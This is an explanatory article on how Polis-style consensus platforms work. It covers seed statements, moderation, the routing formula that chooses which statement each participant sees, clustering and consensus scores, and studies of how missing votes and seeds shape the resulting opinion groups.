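# Seed statements and statement routing on Polis-style consensus platforms

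## How Polis turns statements and votes into groups and consensus

Polis is an open-source web application for finding out what a large group thinks. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software sorts the participants into opinion groups, sets of people who vote alike, and lists the statements that divide the groups and the ones they agree on. Its developers began work in 2012, and it became widely known through vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process for consulting the public on new laws. Public bodies in Finland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have since used it, as has the AI company Anthropic. The largest known conversation, which the German political movement Aufstehen ran in 2018, had more than 33,000 participants.

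The convener, the person or body that sets up a Polis conversation, writes an opening batch of statements called seed statements. The software then chooses, vote by vote, which statement each participant sees next, following a rule called routing. Together, the seStatements and routing determine which votes exist, and the software computes groups and common ground from those votes alone. How far these two choices can change the outcome therefore matters to anyone who reads a Polis report as a finding about public opinion.

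### From the prompt to the vote

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), an analysis of 119 Polis conversations, explains the process using the toy question of whether cats or dogs make the better pet. The convener begins with a prompt, which has a topic line and an optional description. In its guide *Prompt*, the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, recommends open-ended and controversial subjects because a question with few possible answers gives dull results. In *Polis*, the developers' account of the method, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) write that leading questions such as "Should we ban all guns?" also suit it badly.

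Next the convener writes the seeds, for instance "Dogs are more loyal" and "Cats require less care". These set the tone and give the first participants something to vote on. *Seed Comments*, a page of Polis' documentation (which calls statements "comments"), advises conveners to start with a few and to cover both sides of the issue. Conveners can add seeds through a separate form without voting on them, and can have the seeds appear first. They can also add meta-statements such as "I currently own a cat", which record facts about participants. Meta-statements help people interpret the groups afterwards, but the software leaves them out when it calculates the groups.

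A participant who opens the link sees one statement on a card, three buttons (agree, disagree, pass) and a count of the statements that remain. Participants cannot browse a list of statements or reply to each other. In a box below the card, they can add a perspective they find missing as a new stand-alone statement of at most 140 characters, such as "Rabbits are undervalued". The software automatically records that the writer agrees with the new statement, and may then show it to other participants. Participants can leave at any time, and the median first session in Gelauff's data lasts about four minutes.

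The moderation scheme determines whether other people see the rabbit statement straight away. Strict moderation hides a statement until the convener approves it, while permissive moderation shows it at once and removes it only if the convener rejects it. Under either scheme, the convener can approve, reject or ignore each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* gives strict as the default. It suggests rejecting spam, duplicates and statements that contain two ideas, since votes on those are hard to interpret. The convener can split a two-idea statement and resubmit the parts as seeds. People are not told whether their statements were approved or rejected. Small and colleagues concede that removing statements can introduce bias, and that Polis depends on benevolent moderators who do not suppress whole topics.

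### From the votes to a map

Suppose six people have voted on the two seeds, Eva's statement about rabbits, and one Ana added about shelters. The software stores their votes in a vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.

| | Dogs are more loyal (seed) | Cats require less care (seed) | Rabbits are undervalued (Eva) | Pets should come from shelters (Ana) |
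|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Chloe | +1 | | −1 | |
| Dan | −1 | +1 | | +1 |
| Eva | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Farid | | +1 | | +1 |

Six of the 24 cells are empty, and real matrices have far more gaps. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection has 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant is 32.5, which would leave a typical row about three-quarters blank. The blank share is even larger in big conversations. The Computational Democracy Project puts average participation at 20 to 60 votes, while a conversation with thousands of participants can have 1,000 statements or more.

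The next steps need a complete table, so the software fills each gap with the average of the votes in the same column, a form of imputation. Farid never voted on the loyalty of dogs. Three people agreed with that statement and two disagreed, so the software enters (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2 in his cell. The rows of people with very few votes would contain mostly averages, and these people would bunch together in the middle of the map, so Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes. Gelauff notes exceptions for people who have voted on everything available and for very small conversations like this one.

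Each person's row of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. Nobody can picture a space of 128 dimensions, so principal component analysis reduces it to two. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. These become the axes of a flat map. A statement strongly influences an axis when votes on it vary widely and move together with votes on other statements. People who find dogs more loyal also tend to deny that cats need less care, so a single axis can represent both columns. In the small matrix, the first axis runs from dog people to cat people and captures about 70 per cent of the variation. The procedure doesn't use the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

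Polis uses k-means clustering to find groups on the map. This places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. Polis tries between two and five groups and favours the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group with how far they are from the others. In the example, Ana, Ben and Chloe form one group, and Dan, Eva and Farid form the other. Because Polis tries at least two groups, it looks for a division even among people who hardly differ. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that no single method is right for detecting groups, and defends k-means as old, limited and easy to interpret.

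### What divides the groups and what unites them

For every group and every statement the software estimates a rate of agreement:

P(g, c) = (agree votes on statement c in group g + 1) / (all votes on c in group g + 2)

The vote count includes passes. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted, and keep it from jumping to 0 or 1 after only one or two votes.

Polis finds what sets a group apart by dividing the group's agreement rate on each statement by the rate among everyone else. All three dog people agreed that dogs are more loyal, so their rate is 4/5. Neither of the two cat people who voted on it agreed, so their rate is 1/4, and the ratio is 3.2. The software weights these ratios by a test of statistical significance and lists the top statements as representative of the group. It does the same for disagreement and uses those results when a group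 has no distinctive agreements.

The measure of unity is group-aware consensus. It is the product of the agreement rates in all the groups:

C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × … × P(gₖ, c)

If the rate is 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in the other, the statement scores 0.72. In the pet conversation, the shelter statement has rates of 0.75 and 0.6 and scores 0.45, while "Dogs are more loyal" gets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Statements that every group tends to agree with are called bridging statements, and readers of Polis reports can find them by sorting by this score.

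Multiplication gives each group something close to a veto, whatever its size. With three groups, rates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1 produce a score of 0.09, while 0.75 in every group produces 0.42. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same measure, presents it as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. It also warns that the score can vary a great deal with the groups the clustering happens to produce. The number of groups affects the score too. A rate of 0.8 in every group yields 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. Only agreement raises the score, so a statement that all groups reject scores near zero even though they are just as united on it. The same shared opinion can therefore appear at the top or the bottom of the list, depending on whether its author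 phrased it positively or negatively.

### The wiki survey, and why nobody votes on everything

An ordinary questionnaire avoids empty cells by putting the same fixed questions to everyone, but it can only measure what its designers thought of. In *Wiki Surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2015) proposed a survey that grows through contributions from its respondents, as Wikipedia does. They cite an experiment on what people value in a job. When the question came with five ready-made answers, almost everyone chose one of them. When it was open, nearly 60 per cent gave an answer outside those five. People confine themselves to the options they are given, so the results of a closed survey don't show what it missed.

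Salganik and Levy define a wiki survey as greedy, collaborative and adaptive. It is greedy because it accepts as much or as little as each person wants to contribute, collaborative because respondents add items for later respondents to evaluate, and adaptive because it uses the answers so far to choose what to ask next. Polis has all three properties, and its developers describe it in these terms.

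The empty cells follow from the same design. More participants bring more statements, and soon there are more than anyone will vote on. Someone who votes on the first day must also come back to vote on a statement written on the third, and Gelauff finds that only about 8.5 per cent demonstrably return for a second session. The share of statements people vote on depends largely on how many the convener lets in. The median participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements in conversations with a small, closed set, and on 15 per cent in open-ended ones, though participants in both cast broadly similar numbers of votes.

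So the platform needs a rule for choosing which statements people see. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, distinguishes between showing everyone the same ranked list and showing different items to different people. Polis does the second. It draws the next statement at random, but it is designed to weight the draw by each statement's priority, which depends on how people have voted on the statement so far and on how few votes it has. Routing that depends on earlier votes is called adaptive routing.

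All Our Ideas, a related platform that Salganik and Levy built to demonstrate the wiki survey, works differently from Polis. It shows two ideas side by side and asks which is better. It then ranks all the ideas in a single list, scoring each by the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another idea chosen at random. It has no opinion groups, and so no concept of bridging between them. When the New York mayor's office used it for the city's sustainability plan, the office started with 25 seed ideas. Additions from respondents and community meetings brought the active pool to 269 and included eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The site's routing favours pairs with few votes, because uniform sampling would have left the newer ideas with less precise scores than the seeds.

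Remesh is closer to a moderated meeting than Polis is. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which a moderator sends out a series of open questions, often live. Participants answer in their own words, then vote on a sample of other people's answers, both singly (agree or disagree) and in pairs. A statistical model predicts the missing votes. The organisers choose demographic groups beforehand, such as nationality or age, whereas Polis derives its groups from the votes. Konya and colleagues ranked answers partly by the lowest agreement rate in any group, so an answer with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 in two groups scores 0.8 on this measure. The moderator's questions are, in effect, the seeds.

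### Where seeds and routing enter

In Polis, the choice of seed statements and the way statements are routed influence a conversation before anyone votes, because they affect what people read. The earliest participants see only seeds, and Polis asks them to add what is missing from the conversation, so their answers are reactions to the statements they have just read. A convener who seeds only comparisons of cats with dogs may get more of the same, or may prompt someone to mention rabbits. Polis allows either, and only evidence from actual conversations or experiments can show which is more common.

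Seeds are available from the first minute, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements receive a disproportionate share of the votes even though routing favours new ones. The number of votes affects the consensus score because of the added 1 and 2 in the formula. If four people in each of two groups vote on a statement and all agree, it scores 0.69. With forty unanimous votes in each group, it would score 0.95. A late statement with unanimous support can therefore rank below an early one that a tenth of the voters in each group reject.

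The map depends on which columns exist and which of their cells contain real votes. Without the two seed statements, the rows of Ana, Dan and Farid in the small matrix would be identical, each with a single vote in favour of shelters. No clustering method could then tell the dog person from the two cat people, because no column would record that they disagree. A convener who seeds ten statements on one dispute and none on another makes the first far easier to detect. Routing also affects the map, because it determines which cells receive votes and which ones the software has to fill with averages.

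Finally, the convener can reject a statement, in which case the software sets its column to zero and the votes already cast on it no longer affect the map. Other statements stay in the conversation but get so few votes that their scores remain near the starting value, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with two groups. That is higher than the 0.2 for "Dogs are more loyal", a statement that split the voters. A low position in the list can mean that the groups disagreed or that the routing rule seldom showed the statement to anyone.

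## How the next statement is chosen: what the source code shows

After each vote, the Polis server picks the participant's next statement in a weighted lottery. Polis developers describe the steps in an internal analysis of the code, which they used to plan a rewrite of the platform's mathematics in the Python language. The server gathers the statements that moderation allows and that the participant hasn't voted on. It looks up the current priority of each one and gives a weight of 1 to any statement that has none. Then it draws one at random:

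chance of seeing statement c = priority of c / total priority of all statements the participant has not voted on

If three statements remain, with weights of 49, 4 and 1, their chances of being chosen next are about 91, 7 and 2 per cent. Small and colleagues mistakenly write that the total weight covers the statements a participant has voted on, but the server code adds up the weights of those not yet voted on.

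A separate program, the math worker, recalculates the priorities, the map and the groups as votes arrive. A statement submitted since the last recalculation has no priority yet, so it enters the draw with the default weight of 1.

### The priority formula

Gelauff extracted the formula from the source code:

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)

p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

importance = a × (1 − p) × (E + 1)

priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

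A is the number of agree votes on the statement, P the number of passes, S the number of votes of all kinds, and E the statement's extremity, meaning its distance from the centre of the map. Small and colleagues published the same formula in different notation in 2021, and it also appears in the internal analysis, so there is little doubt about what the code is meant to compute. The developers explain the purpose of each term but don't prove that the combination achieves those purposes. Computer scientists have since proved guarantees for other routing rules.

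The agreement rate a resembles the group rates used to calculate group-aware consensus, but pools all the groups. Both a and the factor 1 − p start at one half. The agreement rate approaches zero for a statement that nobody supports, and 1 − p falls toward zero as the share of people who pass on a statement rises. Neither factor can exceed 1, so they can only lower a statement's priority.

The code adds up votes by group, and people usually aren't placed in a group until they have cast seven votes. Until they are in a group, their votes don't affect a statement's priority. Many people leave before then; in Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session.

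Small and colleagues imagine a participant who agrees with one statement and votes on nothing else. They define the statement's extremity as this participant's distance from the centre of the map. Extremity is large for statements that strongly influence the map's axes, such as the one about the loyalty of dogs, and zero when everyone has voted the same way. It is also small when few people have voted, because the remaining cells all contain the same average, which can't separate anyone. A statement with votes from a tenth of the participants has, very roughly, a tenth of the influence on the map that it would have if everyone had voted. A divisive new statement therefore has low extremity until many people have voted on it.

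The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen, then approaches 1. The bonus depends on votes, not time, so a statement that nobody sees keeps its bonus. Finally, the code squares the product of all the factors, which turns a threefold difference between two statements into a ninefold one.

Meta-statements such as "I currently own a cat" bypass the formula and have a fixed priority of 7² = 49. In a new conversation with three meta-statements and 20 seeds that nobody has voted on, a participant has about a 59 per cent chance of seeing a meta-statement first.

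### What the first votes do to a statement

With extremity at zero, the formula gives the following priorities.

| Votes so far | All agree | Half agree, half disagree | All disagree | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 15.10 | 5.43 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 6.35 | 1.89 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A statement with no votes has agreement and pass rates of one half and a bonus of 9, so its priority is (0.5 × 0.5 × 9)² = 5.06. After ten agree votes, the agreement rate is 11/12, the pass rate is 1/12 and the bonus is 3, so the priority is (11/12 × 11/12 × 3)² = 6.35. A popular statement gains weight over its first few votes, then gradually loses it as the bonus fades, so other statements become more likely to be chosen.

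New statements have a smaller advantage than the bonus alone would give them. An unvoted statement has a bonus of 9, while one with ten agreements and ten disagreements has a bonus of 1.5. The ratio is 6, or 36 after squaring. But the formula sets the unvoted statement's pass rate at one half, while participants have rarely passed on the older one, so the real advantage is about tenfold, as Gelauff notes. A participant's own statement may have a larger advantage, since Polis records its author's agreement. If the author already belongs to a group, the statement's first calculated priority is about 12.5.

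Disagreements have no term of their own, but they lower the agreement rate by increasing S without increasing A. A statement with ten agreements and one with ten disagreements have the same bonus and pass rate, but their agreement rates are 11/12 and 1/12. The ratio is 11, which becomes 121 when squared. For n unanimous votes, the squared ratio is (n + 1)², so at thirty votes it is 31² = 961. Gelauff gives both figures for statements of equal extremity, a condition that unanimous statements always meet because their extremity is zero.

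Statements that early voters reject therefore appear less and less often. This saves time if everyone else would have rejected them too, but early voters may not resemble later ones. Suppose a convener's link reaches a dog owners' club first, and its members all disagree with "Cities should build more cat shelters". After ten such votes the statement has a weight of 0.05. Cat owners who arrive the next day would support the statement and reveal a division, but they will seldom see it. The formula can't register the statement's extremity until some of them have voted.

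The same happens to statements that every group rejects. A statement such as "Nobody should keep pets" would collect few votes after the first ten. Such statements already rank near the bottom for group-aware consensus, and routing leaves fewer votes for finding them by other means.

In Gelauff's collection, 81.7 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing may have raised this share, because a statement that starts badly is less likely to reach ten votes. It is equally possible that people mostly write statements others can accept, and the percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

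Passes lower a statement's weight even more, because they reduce both rates at once. Four passes at the start cut the weight from 5.06 to 0.024. If a participant still has 127 other statements to vote on, with an average weight of 1, the chance of drawing this one is about 1 in 5,000. The median conversation in Gelauff's data has 10,449 votes, so the statement might appear only a couple more times. If someone who is shown it then agrees, its weight would rise sevenfold, to 0.17.

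The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* justifies the penalty by saying that passes suggest a statement is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused. It also mentions an active discussion about whether people pass on expert opinions because the language is technical. If they do, the formula lowers the priority of statements that specialists understand and most people don't, even when the specialists disagree sharply about them.

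### When a divisive statement overtakes a popular one

Extremity can move a less popular statement ahead of a unanimous one. A statement with five agreements and five disagreements has a priority of 1.89 when its extremity is 0, 7.56 when it is 1 and 17.0 when it is 2. A statement with ten agreements has a priority of 6.35. The split statement moves ahead once its extremity exceeds 0.83 (E + 1 > 11/6). At thirty votes each, the threshold is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as votes increase. A statement with two agreements and eight disagreements overtakes the unanimous one only when its extremity exceeds 2.67.

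Whether statements reach such values depends on how the software places people on the map. To correct for the pull of averages towards the centre, Polis multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For a participant who voted on 32 of 128 statements, the factor is 2. The imaginary participant used to calculate the extremity measure has only one vote, so its factor would be √128, or about 11.

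A statement's influence on an axis is called its loading. The squares of all the loadings on an axis add up to 1, so with 128 statements a typical loading is 1/√128, and the correction scales this to 1. A statement with evenly split votes and typical loadings on both axes then has an extremity of √2, or about 1.4, which is above the threshold. In a well-attended conversation, ordinary divisive statements can therefore outrank unanimous ones once enough people have voted on them. During the first votes, when extremity is still small, popularity matters more.

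Wording still affects the odds. Suppose eight people agree with "Cats require less care" and two disagree, while the votes are reversed for "Cats require as much care as dogs". If both versions had the same extremity, the popular one would have nine times the priority. But the imaginary participant always agrees, and an agreement is further from the average vote on the unpopular version. The average votes are 0.6 and −0.6, so the distances are 0.4 and 1.6. Using these distances as the extremities gives priorities of 8.3 and 3.2. The developers' definition thus narrows the gap between a statement and its negation, though the popular wording still has more than double the priority in this example.

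Small and colleagues acknowledge that routing also distorts the map. The correction for people with few votes treats those votes as a fair sample of all the statements. But the lottery favours statements with high loadings, so people's early votes tend to be on the most divisive statements, and the correction may push newcomers too far from the centre.

### The same odds for everyone

The formula uses only a statement's vote totals, its extremity and whether it is a meta-statement. The only information the server adds about the participant is which statements they haven't voted on. A dog person and a cat person with the same statements left therefore have the same chance of seeing any given one. Polis adapts to the crowd as a whole. It doesn't favor statements that a particular person is likely to agree with, as a social media feed might, or statements that would best locate that person on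 the map.

As people vote, high-priority statements disappear from their lists, and lower-priority ones become more likely to be shown. Someone who votes on everything will see even the statement that began with four passes. Votes on low-priority statements therefore come disproportionately from the most active participants, whose opinions may differ from those of people who leave after a few minutes.

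The internal Polis analysis describes one optional exception to the ordinary lottery. Polis can label clusters of statements by topic, using a language model, and let participants choose the topics they care about. The host of the software can then reserve a fraction of the draws for statements on those topics, each with an equal chance of being drawn. If no such statements are left, the server returns to the ordinary lottery.

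A member of the project who posts as colinmegill argued in July 2025 that something of this kind is necessary for conversations to reach millions of statements. The same post suggested testing a mix of 30 per cent personal topics, 30 per cent globally important statements and 30 per cent weighted random draws. Such a mix would change which people vote on which statements. If cat owners chose cats as a topic, for example, they would cast most of the votes on statements about cats, and the software would have to estimate everyone else's views on the subject.

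### Divisiveness or consensus?

The Computational Democracy Project's documentation describes the purpose of routing in different ways. Its *FAQ* says Polis prioritises divisive statements because consensus statements carry less information for forming groups. *Semi Randomly* likewise says participants are more likely to see statements with high variance and less likely to see ones that people pass on. *Comment Routing*, however, lists four considerations: how well a statement predicts people's positions on the map, how likely it is to foster consensus, how new it is, and how often people pass on it.

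The longer list is closer to the code. The FAQ leaves out the agreement rate, which can matter more than divisiveness. If both have an extremity of zero, a statement with ten agreements has more than three times the weight of one with an even split, and its weight remains greater until the split statement's extremity reaches 0.83. The claim in *Semi Randomly* that the lottery ensures an even spread of votes is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Any accepted statement can appear, but the spread will be far from even when one statement has 961 times the weight of another.

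The agreement rate is a weak measure of consensus because it pools the participants in all the groups and ignores how agreement divides between them. For example, a conversation might have a group of 80 people and a group of 20, all of whom have voted on two statements. Everyone in the large group agrees with the first statement, and everyone in the small group disagrees. The second statement has the support of 80% of each group, which is 64 people in the large group and 16 in the small one. Both statements have the same agreement rate, 80 out of 100.

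The majority's statement separates the groups and the bridging statement doesn't, so the majority's statement will have the higher extremity. If the values are 1 and 0, the lottery gives the majority's statement four times the weight of the bridging one. Polis would then show it to participants much more often, even though its group-aware consensus score is about 0.04 and the bridging statement's is about 0.61. The agreement term does help bridging statements when the alternative is a statement that most people reject, but nothing in the formula favours support across groups over the support of one large group.

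### Uniform, weighted, and uniform again

Not every Polis conversation used this formula. Gelauff distinguishes four periods in the history of the main version of the software.

| Period | How Polis drew the next statement |
|---|---|
| Until January 2018 | All statements had equal chances |
| January 2018 to March 2025 | Chances followed the priority formula |
| March 2025 to July 2026 | All statements had equal chances because of a fault |
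| From July 2026 | Chances followed the priority formula again |

Small and colleagues recall that they had no routing during the first period, at the time of Taiwan's 2015 conversation about Uber. They managed the shortage of votes by advising moderators to limit the number of statements more strictly than they later did. When every statement has an equal chance of being shown, each extra one takes votes from all the others, including those that participants find confusing.

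An equal draw still favours seeds. If people arrive at a steady rate, a statement added halfway through will get, on average, at most about half as many votes as a seed. The weighted draw reduces this disadvantage for new statements that people like, but it shows new statements that people reject or pass on less often than an equal draw would.

Gelauff attributes the 2025–2026 period to a bug in the source code. Missing priorities would produce the same symptom, because the server gives every statement without a priority a weight of 1, so losing all the priorities would turn the lottery into an equal draw. The internal analysis lists priorities as missing from the main Python version of the mathematics. A message attached to colinmegill's July 2025 code change describes a bug that had set every priority in that version to 0, which the server also replaces with 1. Either problem could explain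 the fault, but neither document connects them to what happened on the live platform.

The fault limits what anyone can conclude from the source code alone. For sixteen months, a convener who relied on the intended formula would have misunderstood how Polis chose statements for participants. The fault also created a natural experiment, if researchers can establish which conversations it affected. A conversation's date isn't always enough to establish this, because anyone can run a modified or outdated copy of Polis. Aufstehen, for example, used a modified copy for its 2018 conversation, which may not have included that January's change. The exported data also don't record which statements each person saw or the odds of each statement being shown. Researchers can estimate the intended priorities from the votes, but they can't reproduce the random draws.

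### Seeds first, or the participant's own order

A convener can override the lottery by having Polis show the seeds before other statements. Without this setting, the formula treats seeds and participant statements alike, and seeds benefit only from being early. With it, their advantage is much stronger. In Gelauff's data, the median participant casts 28 votes in the first session. If a convener puts 25 seeds first, that participant casts only three votes on other people's statements. The quarter of participants who cast six votes or fewer vote only on seeds.

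If seed statements are shown first and most people vote on the same 25, few votes on those statements will be missing, so the software can compare participants using real votes instead of averages. But the groups will depend mainly on disputes the convener thought of in advance, and participants' own statements will get votes mostly from people willing to continue past the seeds. Gelauff found a record of this setting for only nine of the 119 conversations, so its overall use is unknown.

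Agora, a separate platform that reimplements the Polis method, lets participants choose which statements to vote on, in any order. This removes the lottery's bias toward popular statements and prevents a few early passes from making a statement unlikely to be shown. It also means that which votes are missing depends on participants' interests. If cat owners vote mainly on statements about cats and skip those about dogs, the agreement rate on a statement about dogs will reflect the views of people who care about dogs, and could differ from the rate among all participants.

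## How statements and missing votes shape the groups: what recomputation shows

Anyone can download the votes from an open Polis conversation and recalculate the groups with one thing changed, such as how missing votes are filled in or where the clustering starts. If the groups change while the votes stay the same, the change comes from the method. Small invented conversations also help, because whoever invents them knows what every participant really thinks.

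### Three statements against one

Suppose 400 people disagree about two issues. Issue A is whether dogs make better pets than cats, and issue B is whether landlords should have to accept pets. Each issue splits them in half, and views on one don't predict views on the other, so 100 people hold each of the four combinations of views. The conversation contains three statements on A and one on B, and everyone votes on all four statements according to their views.

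Each column has a variance of 1, because half the votes are +1 and half are −1. The three columns on A vary together, so principal component analysis combines them into one axis with a variance of 3. The axis for B has a variance of 1. On the map, the four combinations form the corners of a rectangle √3 times as wide as it is high. k-means forms two groups by reducing the squared distance between people and the centre of their group. Splitting people by A leaves an average squared distance of 1, compared with 3 for splitting by B, so the software separates dog people from cat people. With one statement on A and three on B, the same 400 people would split into supporters and opponents of the rule for landlords.

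With votes this tidy, splitting participants into four groups, one for each corner, would give the best silhouette coefficient. Real votes are messier and usually produce two groups. Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff lists a count.

Now a participant adds "Landlords should not charge a pet deposit". Of the people who support B, 90 per cent agree, as do 30 per cent of those who oppose it. Dog people and cat people each include equal numbers of B's supporters and opponents, so 60 per cent of each agree. If the groups split on A, the group-aware consensus score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If they split on B, it is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The statement looks more like common ground when the groups reflect an unrelated dispute.

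For two groups of equal size with agreement rates of m + d and m − d, the score is

(m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²

Here m is the overall support and d is half the difference between the groups. A split that cuts across the statement's real dividing line makes d zero, which gives the statement the highest score its overall support allows. This can change the ranking. Suppose 55 per cent of every combination supports "Vets should publish their prices", so that it scores 0.30 under either split. It ranks below the deposit statement if the groups follow A and above it if they follow B. Adding the deposit statement to the map does not correct the map, because its votes raise the variance of the B axis only from 1 to about 1.6, well short of 3.

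An issue also counts for less when opinion on it is lopsided. If a share q of the participants agrees with a statement and the rest disagree, its column has a variance of 4q(1 − q), which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 when 90 per cent agree. It therefore takes three statements about a dispute with a 10 per cent minority to outweigh one about an evenly split dispute. Small and colleagues describe a similar effect in Taiwan's conversation about Uber. The axis for and against Uber captured 22 per cent of the variance. The next axis, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2 per cent, because people generally favoured regulation. The map left out the other 72 per cent or so. Much of that may have been individual quirks, but any dispute unrelated to the two axes could not affect the groups.

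Such an imbalance can arise without anyone planning it. Small and colleagues note that people become more likely to submit duplicates as a conversation grows, and three versions of the same complaint about dogs add three columns to the vote matrix. A convener can reject duplicates, but has to judge which statements are really the same. Gelauff suggests recording which statements derive from earlier ones, and mentions initial simulations in which this information changed the clustering "quite a bit", but gives no figures. Giving the three statements on A a combined weight of one would weight the two issues equally, but someone would still have to decide which statements belong to which issue.

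### Averages in place of votes

The algorithms can find patterns despite missing votes, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* says, but how the gaps are treated affects which patterns they find.

Principal component analysis begins by subtracting each column's average from the cells in that column, so the averages that Polis fills in for missing votes become zero. A missing vote therefore doesn't move a person away from the centre of the map. On average, a dog lover who has voted on a tenth of the statements ends up only a tenth as far from the centre as an equally convinced dog lover who has voted on all of them.

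The correction for this, which multiplies positions by √(C/Cₚ), closes only part of the gap. For someone who has voted on a tenth of the statements, the factor is √10 (about 3.2), which moves them from 10 to 32 per cent of the full distance. With 128 statements, someone with 32 votes reaches 50 per cent and someone with seven reaches 23 per cent. Multiplying by C/Cₚ without the square root would close the gap in this calculation, but Small and colleagues found that too aggressive early on, because it makes strong assumptions from a few votes. Routing's bias towards divisive statements works in the other direction, and the developers call their approach "somewhat ad hoc".

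With two groups, k-means will usually still put people who have cast few votes in the correct group, although one untypical vote can move them to the other. With three or more groups, it could put a centre among the people in the middle who have cast few votes. That group would then partly reflect how much its members had voted, and a reader of the report might mistake them for moderates.

Small and colleagues also disclosed a bug in the correction, which counted every participant as having voted on all rejected statements. Suppose a convener has rejected 100 of 200 statements and a participant has voted on 20 of the rest. The software would count 120 votes and use a factor of √(200/120), or 1.3, instead of the appropriate √(100/20), or 2.2. In 2021 the developers promised a fix. *Red Dwarf*, an open-source library for reproducing the Polis calculation from raw votes, shows how such an error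 can arise. According to its documentation, Polis Community's *API Reference*, the library imitates Polis by writing a zero into every cell of a rejected column, even for people who never saw the statement. A later step that counts votes can then count those zeros as passes. The code includes a note suggesting empty cells be tried instead.

Filling in missing votes with averages can also blur the boundaries between groups. nishio, in *Phenomenon that Polis with the most votes are lumped together*, imagines three groups that each support a different one of three statements and reject the other two. With support as 1 and rejection as 0, the groups sit at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of a triangle. A member of one group skips the statement that the group supports, leaving (–, 0, 0). Only that group rejects both of the other statements, so the missing vote should be 1. Filling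 it in with the average, 1/3, puts the person between the groups, whereas copying the vote from people with matching votes would correctly give 1. nishio suggests this as a possible but untested reason why busy Polis conversations appear as a single lump.

### When few people have voted on an issue

Statements with few votes lose influence over the map in the same way, but the correction doesn't help them because it rescales people, not statements. Suppose the 400 people from the earlier example have three statements on each issue. The statements on A are seeds that everyone has voted on. Participants added the statements on B later, and a random quarter of the people voted on each.

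The A axis still has a variance of 3. Each column on B now has a variance of 1/4, because three-quarters of its cells hold the average. Any two of these columns share real votes from only one person in 16, so they hardly reinforce each other. For n such statements, the variance of the B axis is

1/4 + (n − 1)/16

With three statements on each issue, the variance on B is 0.375, an eighth of the variance on A, even though the two issues divide people equally. Participants would have to write 45 statements on B to match the three seeds on A, or 12 if the same quarter of the people voted on every statement about B.

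Seeds that everyone sees can determine the main axis of the map even when later statements on another subject far outnumber them. That second subject would have more influence on the map if the routing rule sent the later statements to people who had already voted on related ones than if it spread the same number of votes at random.

### Predicting the missing votes

Researchers who reuse Polis data have filled the gaps in other ways. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) uses matrix factorisation, which describes each person and statement with a few numbers and predicts a vote from how well the two sets of numbers match. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) counts every missing vote as a disapproval. The goal is to find a small set of statements that leaves as few people as possible without one they support. Because 56.3 per cent of the recorded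 responses were approvals, filling the gaps with approvals would make this task trivially easy, so the paper uses disapproval as the worst case. A missing vote can therefore be treated as a mild leaning, a confident prediction or a disapproval, depending on who analyses the data.

In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026), Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues tested whether predicted votes preserve the overall picture of opinion. They used 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh (which routinely predicts missing votes) and the civic platform Make.org. For each consultation, they trained models on 70 per cent of the votes, tuned them on 15 per cent and held back the remaining 15 per cent for testing. The methods ranged from copying the votes of similar participants to asking a language model, but did not include Polis' column averages.

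Models that predicted individual votes well did not reliably preserve the collective result. One check compared each statement's approval rate, after the model had filled in the missing votes, with the 95 per cent confidence interval from the votes people had cast. No model kept more than 95 per cent of statements within that interval in any consultation. Accuracy on individual votes explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the results of this check.

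Lequeu and colleagues also grouped participants before and after using models to predict the missing votes, and compared the results with an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance. The best model averaged 0.229. The treatment of missing votes can therefore change who belongs with whom, but this doesn't show that the predictions made the groups worse, since the original groups also came from incomplete votes and may have been wrong. The test on hidden votes may overstate how well the models predict missing votes, because the hidden votes were a random sample of votes people had chosen to cast. Votes on statements that people never saw, or left before reaching, could be harder to predict.

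Filling missing votes with column averages would do well on the approval check, because it leaves each column's average unchanged. It does badly at preserving differences between groups. Lequeu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 50 per cent support in each of two groups with opposite views on a statement. The model treats the groups equally but erases their disagreement. A column average has the same effect in every cell it fills.

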